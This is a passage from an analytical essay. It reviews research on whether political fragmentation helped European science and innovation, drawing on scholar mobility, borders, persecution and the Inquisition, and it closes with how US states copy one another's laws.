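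Scholars preferred universities that were close to home and had good reputations, and the ablest cared most about reputation. A better reputation mattered 2.24 times as much to a scholar who scored 10 as to one who scored zero, and distance deterred the higher-scoring scholar about 27 per cent less. A library catalogue compiled centuries later is a rough guide to ability, and working at a famous university may itself have made a scholar famous. The pattern held when the researchers corrected for this in several ways.

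Their anecdotes show how this market worked. In 1583 the University of Valence, in south-eastern France, tried to hire a well-known lawyer from Grenoble. He asked for 1,500 pounds a year plus moving costs and a house, and settled for 1,200 pounds and the house. Four local merchants paid part of the cost. A jealous colleague then threatened to leave and got a pay rise.

The researchers estimated this market's effect by comparing the universities' simulated output with what it would have been if scholars had ignored reputation and local self-government when choosing where to work. The market raised output by about 54 per cent before the Black Death, 33 per cent between then and the invention of printing, and 30 per cent after the rise of Protestantism, but only 10 to 15 per cent from 1650 to 1800.

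These figures rely heavily on an assumption about how much scholars benefit from working together. The main version assumes that two equally able scholars produce twice as much at the same university as they would at separate ones. The gain reaches 80 per cent in the early seventeenth century under a stronger assumption, and falls to zero if scholars don't benefit from working together. De la Croix and colleagues say they have no causal evidence linking the market to the Scientific Revolution.

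The late decline makes that link harder to support, since it begins decades before Newton published his laws of motion and gravity in 1687. One possible reason for the decline is that there were by then so many universities that concentrating talent in a few mattered less. Another is that leading scientists were moving to academies, which did research but usually did not teach. Among astronomers and mathematicians who have craters on the Moon named after them, almost 70 per cent were university professors before 1650. Afterwards, 42 per cent were, and 88 per cent belonged to an academy.

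The role of political division is uncertain, and the study's abstract changed between versions. In an early working paper, de la Croix and colleagues wrote that "political fragmentation and the use of a common language (Latin)" had made the market possible. In the published abstract, they credit only Latin. They still say in the conclusion that fragmentation may have helped, along with competition between church and state, because it prevented rulers from controlling universities centrally.

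The edit is unexplained, so little can be concluded from it. But the shorter abstract is closer to what was measured, because the study's main equation includes distance, reputation and a city's self-government, and has no term for political borders. Crediting Latin is also an interpretation, because all these universities used it and there is no group without it for comparison.

Some of the evidence even points to competition under a single ruler. Valence and Grenoble both belonged to the French Crown. Another of the study's examples, the mathematician Jerónimo Muñoz, left Valencia for a better-paid post at Salamanca in 1578, when Philip II ruled both cities. Universities could bid against each other because they had their own money and chose their own staff, and an empire could in principle have allowed both. The Church also helped to unify the market by letting universities, from the late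 thirteenth century, grant a licence to teach at any university in Europe.

### What borders did to skilled people

*Political fragmentation and the spatial allocation of human capital* (Delabastita, Hoste and Maes, 2026) finds that skilled people did not cross political borders freely, which is evidence against the idea that borders helped talent to circulate. The working paper uses a database of notable people who lived between 1500 and 1800, and includes only academics, artists, clergy, inventors and merchants. It counts someone as having moved if they died in a different region from the one where they were born.

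Movement between two regions under the same ruler was on average 172 per cent higher than between similar regions under different rulers, after allowing for distance, population and the lasting characteristics of each region. A border is estimated to have deterred people about as much as making the journey three-quarters longer. The difference in movement grew from about 144 per cent in the sixteenth century to about 200 per cent in the eighteenth.

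Borders often follow mountains or divide people who speak different languages, so this comparison alone cannot show that the borders themselves kept people apart. The researchers therefore studied border changes, comparing pairs of regions that came under a common ruler with pairs that had the same political history until then but remained under separate rulers. Before the change, movement between the paired regions followed the same trend in both groups. Afterwards, it rose by 43 per cent within 25 years and by 91 per cent within a century in the pairs that had come under a common ruler.

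This is much better evidence about borders than the contrast between Europe and China, because it comes from many border changes at different times and places. But places of birth and death don't show whether someone worked abroad and came home. Some of the extra movement between newly joined regions may also have replaced movement to other places, so the total number of moves may have risen by less than these figures suggest.

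The movement of these notable people affected how towns grew. Delabastita and colleagues estimate that a region with 10 per cent more of them had about 2 per cent more urban growth. Nobles, soldiers and statesmen had no such effect. Successful towns also attract talented people, so to separate cause from effect, the researchers used waves of departures from other regions, mostly nearby ones. This method works only if whatever made people leave those regions did not affect the town in some other way. For example, a war that drove out a region's merchants might also have ruined its neighbours' trade.

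The finding weakens the simplest version of the argument, in which division helped because talented people moved around so much, but it does less damage to Mokyr's version. A scholar's threat to leave can protect him even if he never goes, and the jealous professor at Valence got his rise without moving. Counting only the people who moved leaves out such threats. Borders may have given scholars more bargaining power while also making it harder for them to work with the colleagues they would have learned most from.

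The study cannot show which effect was larger for Europe as a whole, because it only compares European regions with one another. If division had made every region equally more inventive, the comparison would not detect the benefit. The study acknowledges that division may have helped Europe overtake the rest of the world, but it shows that division had a cost within Europe and where that cost fell.

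### India, Southeast Asia and China

If division were enough to produce invention, other divided regions should have had something like Europe's scientific revolution. India is the most important case. In simulations by Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues, a large state regularly forms in the north, but the Deccan plateau, the southern climate and the surrounding deserts and mountains stop it from taking the whole subcontinent. This is roughly what happened, and India had several competing states for most of its history.

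It also had excellent mathematicians. In Kerala, in the far south-west, Madhava and his successors found infinite series for pi and trigonometric functions more than two centuries before Europeans did. Their results seem to have circulated mainly among a small group of local teachers and pupils. Sanskrit gave learned Indians a common language across political borders, much as Latin did for Europeans, so political division and a shared language were apparently not enough. Printing may explain part of the difference, since it spread through Europe in the fifteenth century but became common in India only in the nineteenth.

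Southeast Asia was more divided than Europe, both in the simulations and in reality, and had no comparable scientific movement. Defenders of the argument can reply that Southeast Asia's states were too small and fragile, while Europe benefited from having medium-sized ones. Southeast Asia also had far fewer people, and so fewer potential inventors and readers. Each point is reasonable but makes the theory harder to test. If division encourages invention only when there are also states of the right size, enough people, printing and a common scholarly language, Europe may be the only place that has ever met those conditions.

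China is the opposite case, because it was inventive under unified rule. The Song dynasty governed most of China from the late tenth century until it lost the north in 1127. During that time Bi Sheng made movable type, a military manual included recipes for gunpowder, and sailors began to steer by compass. Francis Bacon later named printing, gunpowder and the compass as the three inventions that had changed the world, though he did not know where they came from.

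But the Song is an imperfect example of unity, because it had strong rivals. The Liao, its northern neighbour, was powerful enough to extract yearly payments of silk and silver, and the Song also fought the Xi Xia state in the north-west. These threats gave the Song court good reason to improve its weapons and raise more revenue, so someone who believes that competition between states drives invention could fairly claim the Song as a supporting case. But almost every large empire had a dangerous neighbour at some point, and if having one counts as competition, the theory no longer explains why China and Europe diverged.

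China's own periods of division should be more helpful, because its language and much of its culture carried over from one period to the next. They also provide many years to study. By one count that Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues cite, China was united for only 1,142 of the 2,132 years between the first unification and the end of the empire.

The evidence from China is mixed. The Warring States period produced the rival schools of philosophy that MacAskill admires. During the long division after the Han dynasty, the astronomer Zu Chongzhi calculated pi correctly to seven digits, and nobody is known to have improved on his result for about nine hundred years. But paper came from the united Han empire and woodblock printing from the united Tang. These examples rule out the strong claim that invention in China required division, but they prove little else, because anyone can choose examples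 that suit their view. A proper test would compare inventions per person in each period, but the surviving records are probably too uneven for that.

### One Europe and one China

Even if historians agreed about every invention, they would still have only one Europe and one China to compare. Besides having more governments, Europe had an independent Church, self-governing universities, an alphabet that suited printing, colonies in the Americas and, in Britain, plenty of coal close to water. China had an examination system that rewarded mastery of the Confucian classics, and a land frontier with steppe nomads. Any of these might explain part of the difference, and with two cases historians can't vary one while holding the others fixed. The fractured-land model could simulate its wars 30 times, but nobody has a comparable model of how scientific ideas arise.

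Political division also cannot by itself explain why Europe pulled ahead when it did. Western Europe had been divided for about a thousand years before Copernicus, and for much of that time its technology was behind China's. Division may have become useful only once other things had changed. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues describe one version of this idea, in which a bureaucracy trained on the classics runs a farming society efficiently but cannot produce a scientific revolution. In that case, unity would have harmed China little in 1100 and a great deal in 1700. This explanation is plausible, but it was fitted to two cases after the fact.

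Comparisons within Europe do not clearly favour division either. Germany and Italy were its most divided large regions in the eighteenth century, but the Industrial Revolution began in Britain, which had a single parliament and no internal customs barriers after the union with Scotland in 1707. Defenders can answer that Britain benefited from having rivals abroad and that the theory concerns Europe as a whole, but Europe as a whole is only one case.

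### War and what it rewarded

Europe's division also did harm, much of it through war. The Thirty Years' War began in 1618 as a revolt against the Habsburgs in Bohemia, and drew in Denmark, Sweden, Spain and France. Most estimates put the dead at between 4.5 and 8 million. Hunger and disease killed far more people than battle did, and parts of Germany lost over half their population. Scholars suffered too, and De la Croix and colleagues treat the war as a turning point in their data because of its effect on German universities and their professors' lifespans.

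Rivalry between states was not the only cause of the Thirty Years' War. Much of the fighting took place inside the Holy Roman Empire, where the emperor had too much power for the hundreds of princes and cities to ignore, but not enough to control them. Unified rule did not prevent mass killing either. The Taiping rebellion of 1850 to 1864 killed at least 20 million people in a united China, though China had many times the population of seventeenth-century Germany. A fair account has to compare Europe's wars between states with the civil wars of empires, and it is not obvious in advance which were worse. But if Newton counts as a benefit of division, the people who died when an imperial army burned Magdeburg in 1631 should count as part of the harm.

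The economic historian Philip Hoffman thinks war also made Europeans exceptionally good at making and using guns and warships. In *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015), he describes European politics as a tournament in which rulers spent enormous sums fighting for glory and territory. They fought often, mostly with gunpowder weapons, and copied each other's improvements. Armies learned by doing, and states that could not keep up disappeared. By 1800 Europeans had used their guns and warships to seize a large part of the world.

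Hoffman thinks frequent war led rulers to improve their armies only when rival rulers could raise money on a similar scale. Otherwise, the weaker side would give up. He uses this to explain eighteenth-century India, where wars were common and armies used gunpowder but rulers found it much harder to raise revenue. The fractured-land model leaves out military progress and still produces a divided Europe, so Hoffman's tournament may better explain what Europe's states did with their independence than why they kept it.

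Some military skills had civilian uses. In 1774 the English ironmaster John Wilkinson patented a better way to bore cannon, and James Watt soon relied on his work for accurate steam-engine cylinders. Still, the tournament mainly pushed rulers to fix mistakes that lost battles. A king whose army had bad muskets could lose a province within a year, but he was at no disadvantage if his physicians bled their patients, because his rivals' physicians did the same. Physicians continued the practice into the nineteenth century.

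## Did borders protect persecuted people?

In Mokyr's account, a thinker persecuted by one ruler could keep working in another's territory. Many did, and so did many weavers and merchants who were persecuted only for their religion. But divided authority also exposed some people to violence that a stronger ruler might have prevented, and few of them had a chance to leave.

### The Huguenots in Prussia

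French Protestants, known as Huguenots, had held the right to practise their religion since the Edict of Nantes in 1598. Louis XIV revoked the edict in October 1685, closed their churches and schools, and threatened those who left the country with life imprisonment, slavery or death. He expected only debtors and people without property or skills to want to leave. About 200,000 people fled anyway, according to *Immigration and the Diffusion of Technology* (Hornung, 2014).

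Three weeks after the revocation, Frederick William, the ruler of Brandenburg-Prussia, invited the Huguenots to settle in his lands. He was a Calvinist like them, but he also wanted taxpayers and soldiers, because war and plague had emptied many of his towns. He offered the refugees abandoned houses, loans to start businesses, and fifteen years' exemption from most taxes. Some 16,000 to 20,000 came to a country of about 1.5 million people.

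Prussian officials kept lists of the refugees in each French colony, with their names and occupations. Hornung used the lists for 1700 to calculate the Huguenot share of each town's population. He then matched the towns to a government survey of 1802, which recorded the output, materials, workers and looms of 750 textile manufactories. Manufactories in towns that had received more Huguenots produced more from the same inputs. Each extra percentage point of Huguenots in 1700 was associated with about 1.5 per cent more output in 1802. The average share in towns that took refugees was about 6 per cent, which implies that output was roughly 9 per cent higher a century after they arrived.

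The officials might have sent the refugees to towns that were going to prosper anyway, so Hornung used the towns' population losses in the Thirty Years' War as an instrument, meaning something that affected where the Huguenots went but had no other connection with textile productivity in 1802. Officials sent refugees to depopulated towns, and plague had caused much of the population loss. In the 71 towns with usable records, the losses had no clear relationship to a town's earlier size, age or trade routes.

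This method gives an effect about as large as the simple comparison or about twice as large, depending on which population records Hornung used. But the losses are a weak predictor of where Huguenots settled. They scored between 3.7 and 5.7 on a test of instrument strength, below the common minimum of 10. They met that minimum when he counted Huguenot textile workers instead of all Huguenots, and also when he made the less cautious assumption that manufactories in the same town were independent of each other.

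The pattern across industries is more convincing. Roughly 60 per cent of the Huguenots worked in textiles, and Hornung found no overall effect on the 694 manufactories that made other goods. The one exception was soap, which Huguenots made for washing wool. If the refugees had simply gone to promising towns, the leather and tobacco works there should have done well too.

Most of the refugees' own manufactories failed, often soon after their subsidies ran out, because Prussia had little demand for luxury goods. The refugees' skills probably survived through the native apprentices many of them had to train as a condition of state support.

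Prussia probably gained by sheltering persecuted people. It is less clear that Europe as a whole gained, since most of the weavers would presumably have kept weaving in France if Louis had not persecuted them.

### Pierre Bayle in Rotterdam

Writers had more to gain from crossing a border than weavers did, because their work could still reach readers in the country they had left. The philosopher Pierre Bayle, the son of a Huguenot pastor, converted to Catholicism as a student in 1669 and returned to Protestantism the following year. This made him a relapsed heretic under French law, so he fled to Geneva. He later returned to France and taught at the Protestant academy in Sedan until Louis XIV closed it in 1681. The city of Rotterdam then gave him a teaching post.

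Bayle published books from Rotterdam that no French censor would have passed. In 1682 he argued that comets were not warnings from God and that a society of atheists could be orderly. The same year he answered a hostile history of French Calvinism, and the public hangman burned his reply in Paris. The French authorities could not reach Bayle, but in 1685 they arrested his brother Jacob, a pastor, who died in prison after five months. Bayle's next major work defended toleration, even for people whose beliefs are wrong.

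Rotterdam was not entirely safe either. Another Huguenot refugee, the theologian Pierre Jurieu, accused Bayle of undermining religion, and in 1693 the city dismissed Bayle. But nobody imprisoned him or stopped him writing, and he used the time to finish his *Historical and Critical Dictionary* (1697), which corrects earlier scholars' mistakes in long footnotes. The French government banned it, but copies still crossed the border. The literary historian Daniel Mornet searched the catalogues of 500 eighteenth-century French private libraries and found the dictionary in 288, more than any other work.

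So the French could learn from a book their own government had tried to suppress. This is the best case for borders as a way to correct errors, and it depended on a foreign printer, smugglers, and readers who shared the author's language.

### Professors who had to move

Bayle was exceptional, so his case is weak evidence about other exiles. In *Political Fragmentation, Forced Mobility, and Knowledge Accumulation in Europe before 1800* (2026), Becker, de la Croix and colleagues ask whether scholars in general did better work after events forced them to move. They argue that political division produced both the shocks that drove scholars out, such as wars and changes of ruler, and the places where they could go. For example, when the Elector Palatine died in 1583, the Lutheran theologian Philipp Marbach could no longer stay at Heidelberg. He moved to Klagenfurt and then to Strasbourg, where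 he became best known.

Their data, presented in slides in May 2026, cover almost 70,000 professors between 1000 and 1800. They scored each professor's productivity by his presence in library catalogues, Wikipedia and a related database. The average score was 1.26, and Martin Luther had the highest at 19.7. Only about 7 per cent of the professors ever changed institution. Of those who moved, 63 per cent scored above zero, compared with 25 per cent of those who stayed.

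Good scholars may move more because they get more offers. Becker and colleagues therefore looked at moves that followed a battle or an outbreak of plague within 20 kilometres, or the arrival of a new ruler. They report that forced moves raised productivity by 40 per cent.

That figure is easy to misread. A nearby battle raised their measure of movement, the logarithm of one plus the number of moves, by 0.055. Each unit of that measure added 9.229 points of productivity, so the average gain was

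0.055 × 9.229 = 0.51 points

which is 40 per cent of 1.26. This is the average for everyone exposed to a battle, and most of them did not move because of it. The few who did must therefore have gained enormously. On these estimates, going from no moves to one adds about 6.4 points, which is more than Marbach's entire score of 5.9.

A gain that large suggests that moving was not the only cause. A professor with a long career has more chances to live through a plague or a change of ruler, and more time to publish. Becker and colleagues partly address this by tracking publications decade by decade. Scholars who moved after their first shock published more in later decades than those who stayed, and had not been more mobile beforehand. But scholars chose whether to leave, and those who expected to do well elsewhere had more reason to go.

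They also conclude that the Scientific Revolution would have come centuries later without these shocks. This relies on a model in which young scholars learn by spending time with older ones. Knowledge grows in each generation by a factor of

φ(n) = τ × n^(1/α) × (λ/n − δ)^κ

where n is the number of posts a scholar holds, λ is the 28 years he has for learning, and δ is the roughly one year that each move costs. The exponent α measures how unequal scholars are, and κ how much a longer stay helps. Moving lets a scholar meet more people, so he is more likely to find a brilliant one, but he spends less time with each. With their estimates, knowledge does not grow at all if everyone holds one post, and grows by about 22 per cent per generation if everyone holds two.

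The model's lack of growth with one post is an assumption, because the value of τ was chosen to produce it. This in effect rules out progress through books and letters, which Mokyr considers central. Bayle's readers in France, for example, learned from him without meeting him. Because the model excludes this kind of learning, it is bound to make moving look essential.

The data are also weak evidence about borders in particular. A move between two universities under the same king counts as much as a move abroad, plague struck empires too, and none of the three shocks is itself persecution.

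### Science under the Roman Inquisition

The Inquisition that Pope Paul III founded in 1542 is a more direct test, because it prosecuted people for their ideas. Niccolò Buccella, a surgeon born in Padua, dissected corpses with students at the university there. When the Inquisition threatened to arrest him in 1571, he fled to what is now Romania and then to Poland, where he became the king's doctor.

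Departures like Buccella's both protected science and damaged it, since his students in Padua lost their teacher. Dewitte, Drago and colleagues (2023), in *Science under Inquisition*, tried to measure both effects with records of 11,550 notable Europeans born between 1454 and 1618. Among those born before 1522 in places the Inquisition later controlled, 17.8 per cent became scientists, compared with 13.7 per cent elsewhere. Among those born later, the figures were 10.7 and 11.2 per cent.

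Comparing these changes directly would be misleading because scientists who fled Italy raised the numbers elsewhere. Dewitte and colleagues instead modelled how talented people chose careers and places to live, and considered three ways the Inquisition could have affected them:

- Deterrence: scientists avoided places where they might face punishment, and young people who expected to have to emigrate chose other careers.
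- Training: as scientists left or never took up science, the next generation had fewer teachers.
- Culture: people who grew up under the Inquisition came to disapprove of science.

They found that the Inquisition's presence made a scientist about 11 percentage points less likely to live in a place. Training mattered too, but they found no detectable effect of culture. They then simulated a Europe without the Inquisition and compared the share of notable people in science:

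| | With the Inquisition | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| States under the Roman Inquisition | 10.6% | 13.9% |
| Other European states | 11.3% | 12.2% |

The Inquisition thus cut the share of scientists in the states it controlled by about 24 per cent. Dewitte and colleagues do not divide this loss between deterrence and training, which would be hard because in their model teachers became scarce only as a result of deterrence. The finding about culture is less secure. An earlier version of *Science under Inquisition* (Dewitte, Drago and colleagues, 2022) found a small cultural effect, but the later version finds one only when it includes lands under the Spanish Inquisition, which was several decades older.

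The second row of the table matters most for the argument about borders. Borders saved individual scientists such as Buccella, and other countries gained from taking them in. But those countries lost more from the Italians who never became scientists, some of whom would have moved abroad anyway, so European science was still worse off.

The simulation holds wages fixed, and other troubles in Italy after 1542 could have hurt its science. But Dewitte and colleagues get similar results when they compare Italy only with other Catholic countries, and they find that scientists particularly avoided states with many tribunals.

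*Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy* (Blasutto and de la Croix, 2023) estimates that censorship lowered the average output of Italian scholars, measured as the logarithm of their publications, by 34 per cent. About half of this fall came from talented people turning to work that the censors accepted. They could protect themselves without leaving Italy, but their new work was safe partly because it challenged nobody.

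Defenders of the Spanish Inquisition often point out that Spain's Golden Age came after the Inquisition was founded. Cox and Figueroa (2024), in *The Cost of Orthodoxy*, reply that the arts flourished while science declined relative to other countries.

Borders alone did not protect people in Italy. It was divided into about a dozen states, but their rulers needed the Church's support and eventually let the Inquisition in. The Duke of Mantua, for instance, dropped his objections after a cardinal promised him half of everything the inquisitors confiscated. In 1567 the Inquisition executed Pietro Carnesecchi, a Florentine nobleman, despite his closeness to the Duke of Tuscany. Buccella was safe only in a country whose king did not answer to the same authority. Hume's schools had also answered to a single authority across borders in the Middle Ages.

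### Pogroms during the Black Death

As plague spread across Europe in 1348 and 1349, people accused Jews of causing it by poisoning wells. Officials in Savoy tortured Jews into false confessions and sent copies to other towns, including Strasbourg. Towns used these confessions as evidence, which helped persecution spread from one to another. Strasbourg's council defended the Jews, but the guilds overthrew it, and the new council had hundreds of them burned in February 1349, before the plague had reached the city. Debts to the victims were cancelled, and the city shared out their money.

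In *Plague, Politics, and Pogroms* (2018), Theresa Finley and Mark Koyama compared the intensity of these pogroms across the Holy Roman Empire. They found that communities under archbishops, bishops and imperial free cities suffered more intense violence than those under the emperor or secular princes.

Their explanation starts from moneylending. The Church forbade Christians to lend at interest, so Jewish lenders could earn high profits, which rulers taxed heavily in return for protection. In principle this revenue belonged to the emperor, but emperors had sold or pawned much of it, and bishops, cities and nobles competed for shares.

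Suppose a Jewish community pays a ruler 100 florins a year in tax and he expects to collect it for ten years, making the community worth 1,000 florins to him. If a massacre would bring him 600 florins at once through stolen goods and cancelled debts, he gains more by preventing it. But if three authorities share the tax equally, each expects only about 333 florins, so any of them that could seize the 600 would gain by letting the massacre happen. Each also has reason to fear that another will act first. The logic resembles that of the four lords on Epstein's river, though the consequences here are far worse.

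This comparison is observational, and cities under bishops also differed from princes' towns in other ways, such as the strength of their guilds. The result also doesn't show that political division is harmful in general, since the secular princes were separate rulers too and Jews fared better in their lands. Their treatment seems to have depended on whether one ruler had a secure claim to the revenue and enough power to defend it.

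The emperor was also an unreliable protector. In 1349 Charles IV promised a nobleman the three best Jewish houses in Nuremberg for when the city's Jews were next killed, which happened that December. But strong monarchs could expel all the Jews from their entire realms, as Edward I did in England in 1290 and Ferdinand and Isabella did in Castile and Aragon in 1492. The Holy Roman Empire never expelled all its Jews, because nobody had enough control over it. Political division made local massacres more likely but a complete expulsion much harder.

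### Competition over witches

Peter Leeson and Jacob Russ make a related argument about religion in *Witch Trials* (2018). They collected records of more than 43,000 people tried for witchcraft in 21 European countries over five and a half centuries, and of more than 400 conflicts between Catholics and Protestants. Trials were more common where and when the two sides fought harder over territory.

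Leeson and Russ think the churches used witch trials as advertising. Most people believed in witches and wanted protection from them, so a church could attract followers by showing that it took the danger seriously. A church without rivals had less need to do this. Germany, where the Reformation began and the churches competed most, accounted for nearly 40 per cent of those tried. Spain, Italy, Portugal and Ireland, which stayed largely Catholic, together accounted for about 6 per cent.

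Competition between churches is different from competition between governments, but the two overlapped. After 1555 most German princes could choose the official religion of their territories, so religious rivalry often followed political borders. Germany also had many small courts with nobody to check their verdicts, and some historians think this explains its witch trials better than religious rivalry does. Leeson and Russ found that state strength poorly predicted witch trials once they accounted for religious conflict.

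However, powerful central courts sometimes protected people accused of witchcraft. In 1624 the Parlement of Paris, the highest court for much of France, made appeals automatic in witchcraft cases, and its judges overturned many death sentences. The Spanish Inquisition sent an investigator to the Basque country in 1611, and he found no proof of witchcraft. The Inquisition then imposed such strict rules of evidence that executions for witchcraft almost stopped in the courts it controlled. Although an inquisition had driven scientists out of Italy, the Spanish Inquisition was more sceptical of witchcraft charges than many town courts were.

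Competition improved Europe's muskets because armies with bad muskets lost battles. Churches, however, were competing for the loyalty of a public that also believed in witchcraft, so competition made witch trials worse.

### Who could leave, and who was wanted

Borders best protected people who had skills they could carry and somewhere to use them. Even among the Huguenots, whose population in France historians usually put at 700,000 to 800,000, about three-quarters stayed, and most of these at least pretended to convert. Farmers could not take their land with them. In Germany, the Peace of Augsburg of 1555 gave Lutherans and Catholics who rejected their ruler's religion the right to sell their property and leave, but Louis XIV denied his subjects that right.

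The accused in witch trials were mostly women, and many were old and poor. They seldom had warning or money, and a neighbouring town that also believed in witches had no reason to take them in. Jews in 1349 faced much the same problem, because rumours of poison had often reached the next town before they could.

Refugees also needed a ruler who wanted them, and a ruler who protected them because they were useful could stop when they no longer were. By February 1686, only months after inviting the Huguenots, Frederick William had begun to turn away those without skills. Kings of Poland welcomed Jews from Germany partly because they wanted their trade and credit. Strasbourg let Jews return in 1369 to regain their taxes and loans, then expelled them again within twenty years.

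Losing people did not quickly change the policies that had driven them out. In 1689 the military engineer Vauban urged the French government to recall the Huguenots. He estimated that France had lost 80,000 to 100,000 people and 30 million livres, and that thousands of sailors and soldiers had joined its enemies. The government ignored him. The losses were small enough to bear, since even 200,000 emigrants were only about 1 per cent of the population.

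Emigration may even have helped the policy survive. Hirschman warned that exit can weaken voice, because the people who would complain most effectively are often the first to leave. Bayle's books restored some of that voice, but slowly. French Protestants regained the right to marry and register their children's births under their own faith in 1787, 102 years after the revocation, but they still could not worship in public.

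## Do American states learn from one another?

American states often copy each other's laws. But Brandeis's argument for states as laboratories holds only if successful laws spread further than failures and states drop the failures. The spread of one well-studied health programme came close to this pattern. For hundreds of other laws, researchers can partly predict what a state will adopt from what its neighbours have done and, since about 2000, from which party governs it. They have much less evidence that a law's results affect whether other states adopt it.

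### Children's health insurance

In 1997 Congress created the Children's Health Insurance Program for children whose families earned too much for Medicaid, the public insurance for the poor, but could not afford private cover. The federal government paid most of the cost, and each state decided details such as who qualified and what families had to pay. In *States as Policy Laboratories* (2006), Craig Volden studied the changes states made to their programmes between 1998 and 2001.

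His method treats every ordered pair of states in every year as a separate observation. For Ohio and Indiana, he checks whether Ohio made its programme more like Indiana's, and separately whether Indiana made its programme more like Ohio's. Fifty states give 2,450 such pairs a year. An ordinary study of adoption dates shows when Ohio acted, but this method can also test which features of Indiana made Ohio more likely to copy it.

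Volden found strong evidence that states were more likely to copy successful programmes than failing ones. States also copied others with similar politics, populations and budgets, not just their neighbours. Success mattered most for changes that cut a programme's costs. This may mean that states were more willing to learn lessons that saved them money than lessons that required them to spend more.

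This is good evidence for Brandeis's view, but it comes from one programme over four years, under unusually favourable conditions. Every state ran a version of the same scheme for the same purpose, so their results were fairly easy to compare. Washington set that purpose and provided most of the money. The arrangement is closer to the federation with an active centre in the model by Kollman and his co-authors than to fifty governments experimenting on their own.

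### Six hundred laws

*Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States* (DellaVigna and Kim, 2025) looks for general patterns in 602 laws that states adopted between the 1950s and 2020, on subjects ranging from bicycle helmets to abortion. Most of the laws come from a database that political scientists built, and 53 come from economics papers, which tend to study the more important laws.

They found no evidence that rich or populous states were more likely to be the first to adopt a law. California led the list, but Connecticut, a much smaller state, was also near the top, while Texas and Florida were in the middle. States with a larger urban population did innovate more.

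To study how laws spread afterwards, DellaVigna and Kim measured how far each state followed the states that resembled it. Take a state that has not yet passed a law that 16 others have. If five of its 15 nearest neighbours are among the 16, that is about what chance would produce, and the measure is close to 0. If ten of the 15 are, the measure is close to 1. They built similar measures for states with similar populations and economies, states that voted alike in presidential elections, and states where the same party held the governor's office and both legislative chambers. They then estimated how well each measure predicted adoption:

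| Adoption by states with a similar | 1970s | 1980s | 1990s | 2000s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population and economy | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Location | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Presidential vote | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Party in full control | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.64 |

The numbers are logit coefficients, so a value of 0.64 means that the odds of adoption rise by a factor of e^0.64, or about 1.9, when the measure goes from 0 to 1. This would raise a state's 5 per cent chance of adopting a law in a given year to about 9 per cent. In the 1970s, the party coefficient of 0.12 would have raised a 3 per cent chance only to about 3.4 per cent.

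Medicaid is an example of how states' policy choices have become more partisan. When the programme began in 1966, 26 states joined within a year and nearly all within four, and a state's politics did not predict when it joined. In 2014 the federal government offered to pay the full cost of covering more low-income adults for the first three years, and 90 per cent or more after that. Most Democratic states accepted at once, but many Republican states refused, even though a larger share of their residents would have benefited.

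DellaVigna and Kim tested whether state governments were simply following changes in their voters. They controlled for survey measures of voters' opinions and for migration between states. The coefficient on presidential voting since 2000 fell from 0.41 to 0.29, so voters' opinions explain some of the pattern. The coefficient on party control barely changed, from 0.58 to 0.55.

They also looked at what happened when one party gained full control of a state government. Between 1990 and 2020, the probability of adopting a law that suited the new government rose by about 2 percentage points over the following four years, relative to a law that suited its opponents. That is a large increase, given the usual chance of about 5 per cent a year. There was no such effect between 1950 and 1989. This is better evidence than the table that parties cause the difference, because it follows the same state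 before and after the change.

Grumbach, in *From Backwaters to Major Policymakers*, examined 16 policy areas and found that differences between states had grown since the 1970s, so that a person's taxes and right to an abortion depend more and more on where they live. In principle, this gives states more to learn from one another. However, while more laws than before reach between 11 and 20 states within ten years, the number that get past 20 has not grown. This suggests that much of the copying happens only among states run by the same party.

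DellaVigna and Kim could not test directly whether good laws spread further than bad ones, because nobody has measured the effects of most of the 602 laws. Among the few dozen whose effects economists had measured, party control has predicted the spread of laws with good effects since 2000 (0.59) about as well as that of laws with bad, mixed or no effects (0.62). This doesn't prove that states ignore evidence, because the comparison doesn't show which group spread further overall, and many states must have acted before the economists published their results. But if good results regularly persuaded the other party, party control would probably matter less for the laws that worked.

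The database also leaves out repeals, because they are rare. States may amend a bad law or stop enforcing it, which would not count as a repeal. Still, the rarity of repeals weakens the case for seeing states as laboratories, since experiments correct few errors if failed policies are almost never dropped.

### Learning from the other party

None of these patterns proves that states learn from each other. Volden, Ting and Carpenter, in *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion* (2008), compared a model in which governments learn from one another with one in which they learn only from their own experience. They found that governments learning only from their own experience could have produced much of what scholars had accepted as evidence of diffusion. *How Do Public Officials Learn About Policy?* applies this point to parties, noting that two states under the same party may arrive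 at the same law independently because their voters have similar demands.

An experiment can avoid this problem because the researcher decides what each official hears. In *Ideology, Learning, and Policy Diffusion*, Butler, Volden and colleagues (2015) surveyed local officials across the United States, described zoning and home foreclosure policies that other communities had tried, and asked whether the officials wanted to know more. Officials whose ideology inclined them against a policy were less willing to learn about it. They were less reluctant if the description stressed that the policy had succeeded, or that officials of their own party had adopted it elsewhere. Even officials who were sympathetic to a policy were less interested in learning about it from the other party.

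Evidence of success can therefore interest officials, at least when someone shows it to them. But the experiment involved city officials rather than state legislators, and voting against one's party is much riskier politically than asking for more information. The result is therefore compatible with DellaVigna and Kim's findings. A legislator may read about a rival party's success with interest and still vote no, because party leaders or activists would punish a yes vote.

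Politicians also pay attention to how a policy affects the re-election chances of those who adopt it. Gilardi (2010) studied how governments responded to other countries' cuts in unemployment benefits. Right-wing governments were more likely than left-wing ones to imitate a cut if other countries' experience suggested that they could make it and still be re-elected. Left-wing governments were less likely to imitate a cut that seemed to go with higher unemployment.

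### Learning how to win

The legal scholar Michael Livermore based a general objection to Brandeis on this point in "The Perils of Experimentation" (2017). When a state tries a policy, others learn both whether it works and how voters, donors and lobbyists react to it. Politicians and interest groups can use this political information for good or bad purposes, so more experiments can leave the public worse off. For example, an industry that wants weaker pollution rules could promote different versions of a bill in five states, see which provokes the least opposition, and take that version to the other forty-five. Livermore thinks that anyone deciding how much power to give states should weigh the harm such knowledge can do, but he does not conclude that states should stop experimenting.

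The political scientist Jacob Grumbach has found some evidence of political learning. Grossmann reports in *Is democracy declining in the American states?* that Grumbach finds states copy policies that have succeeded electorally, but only from states that the same party controls.

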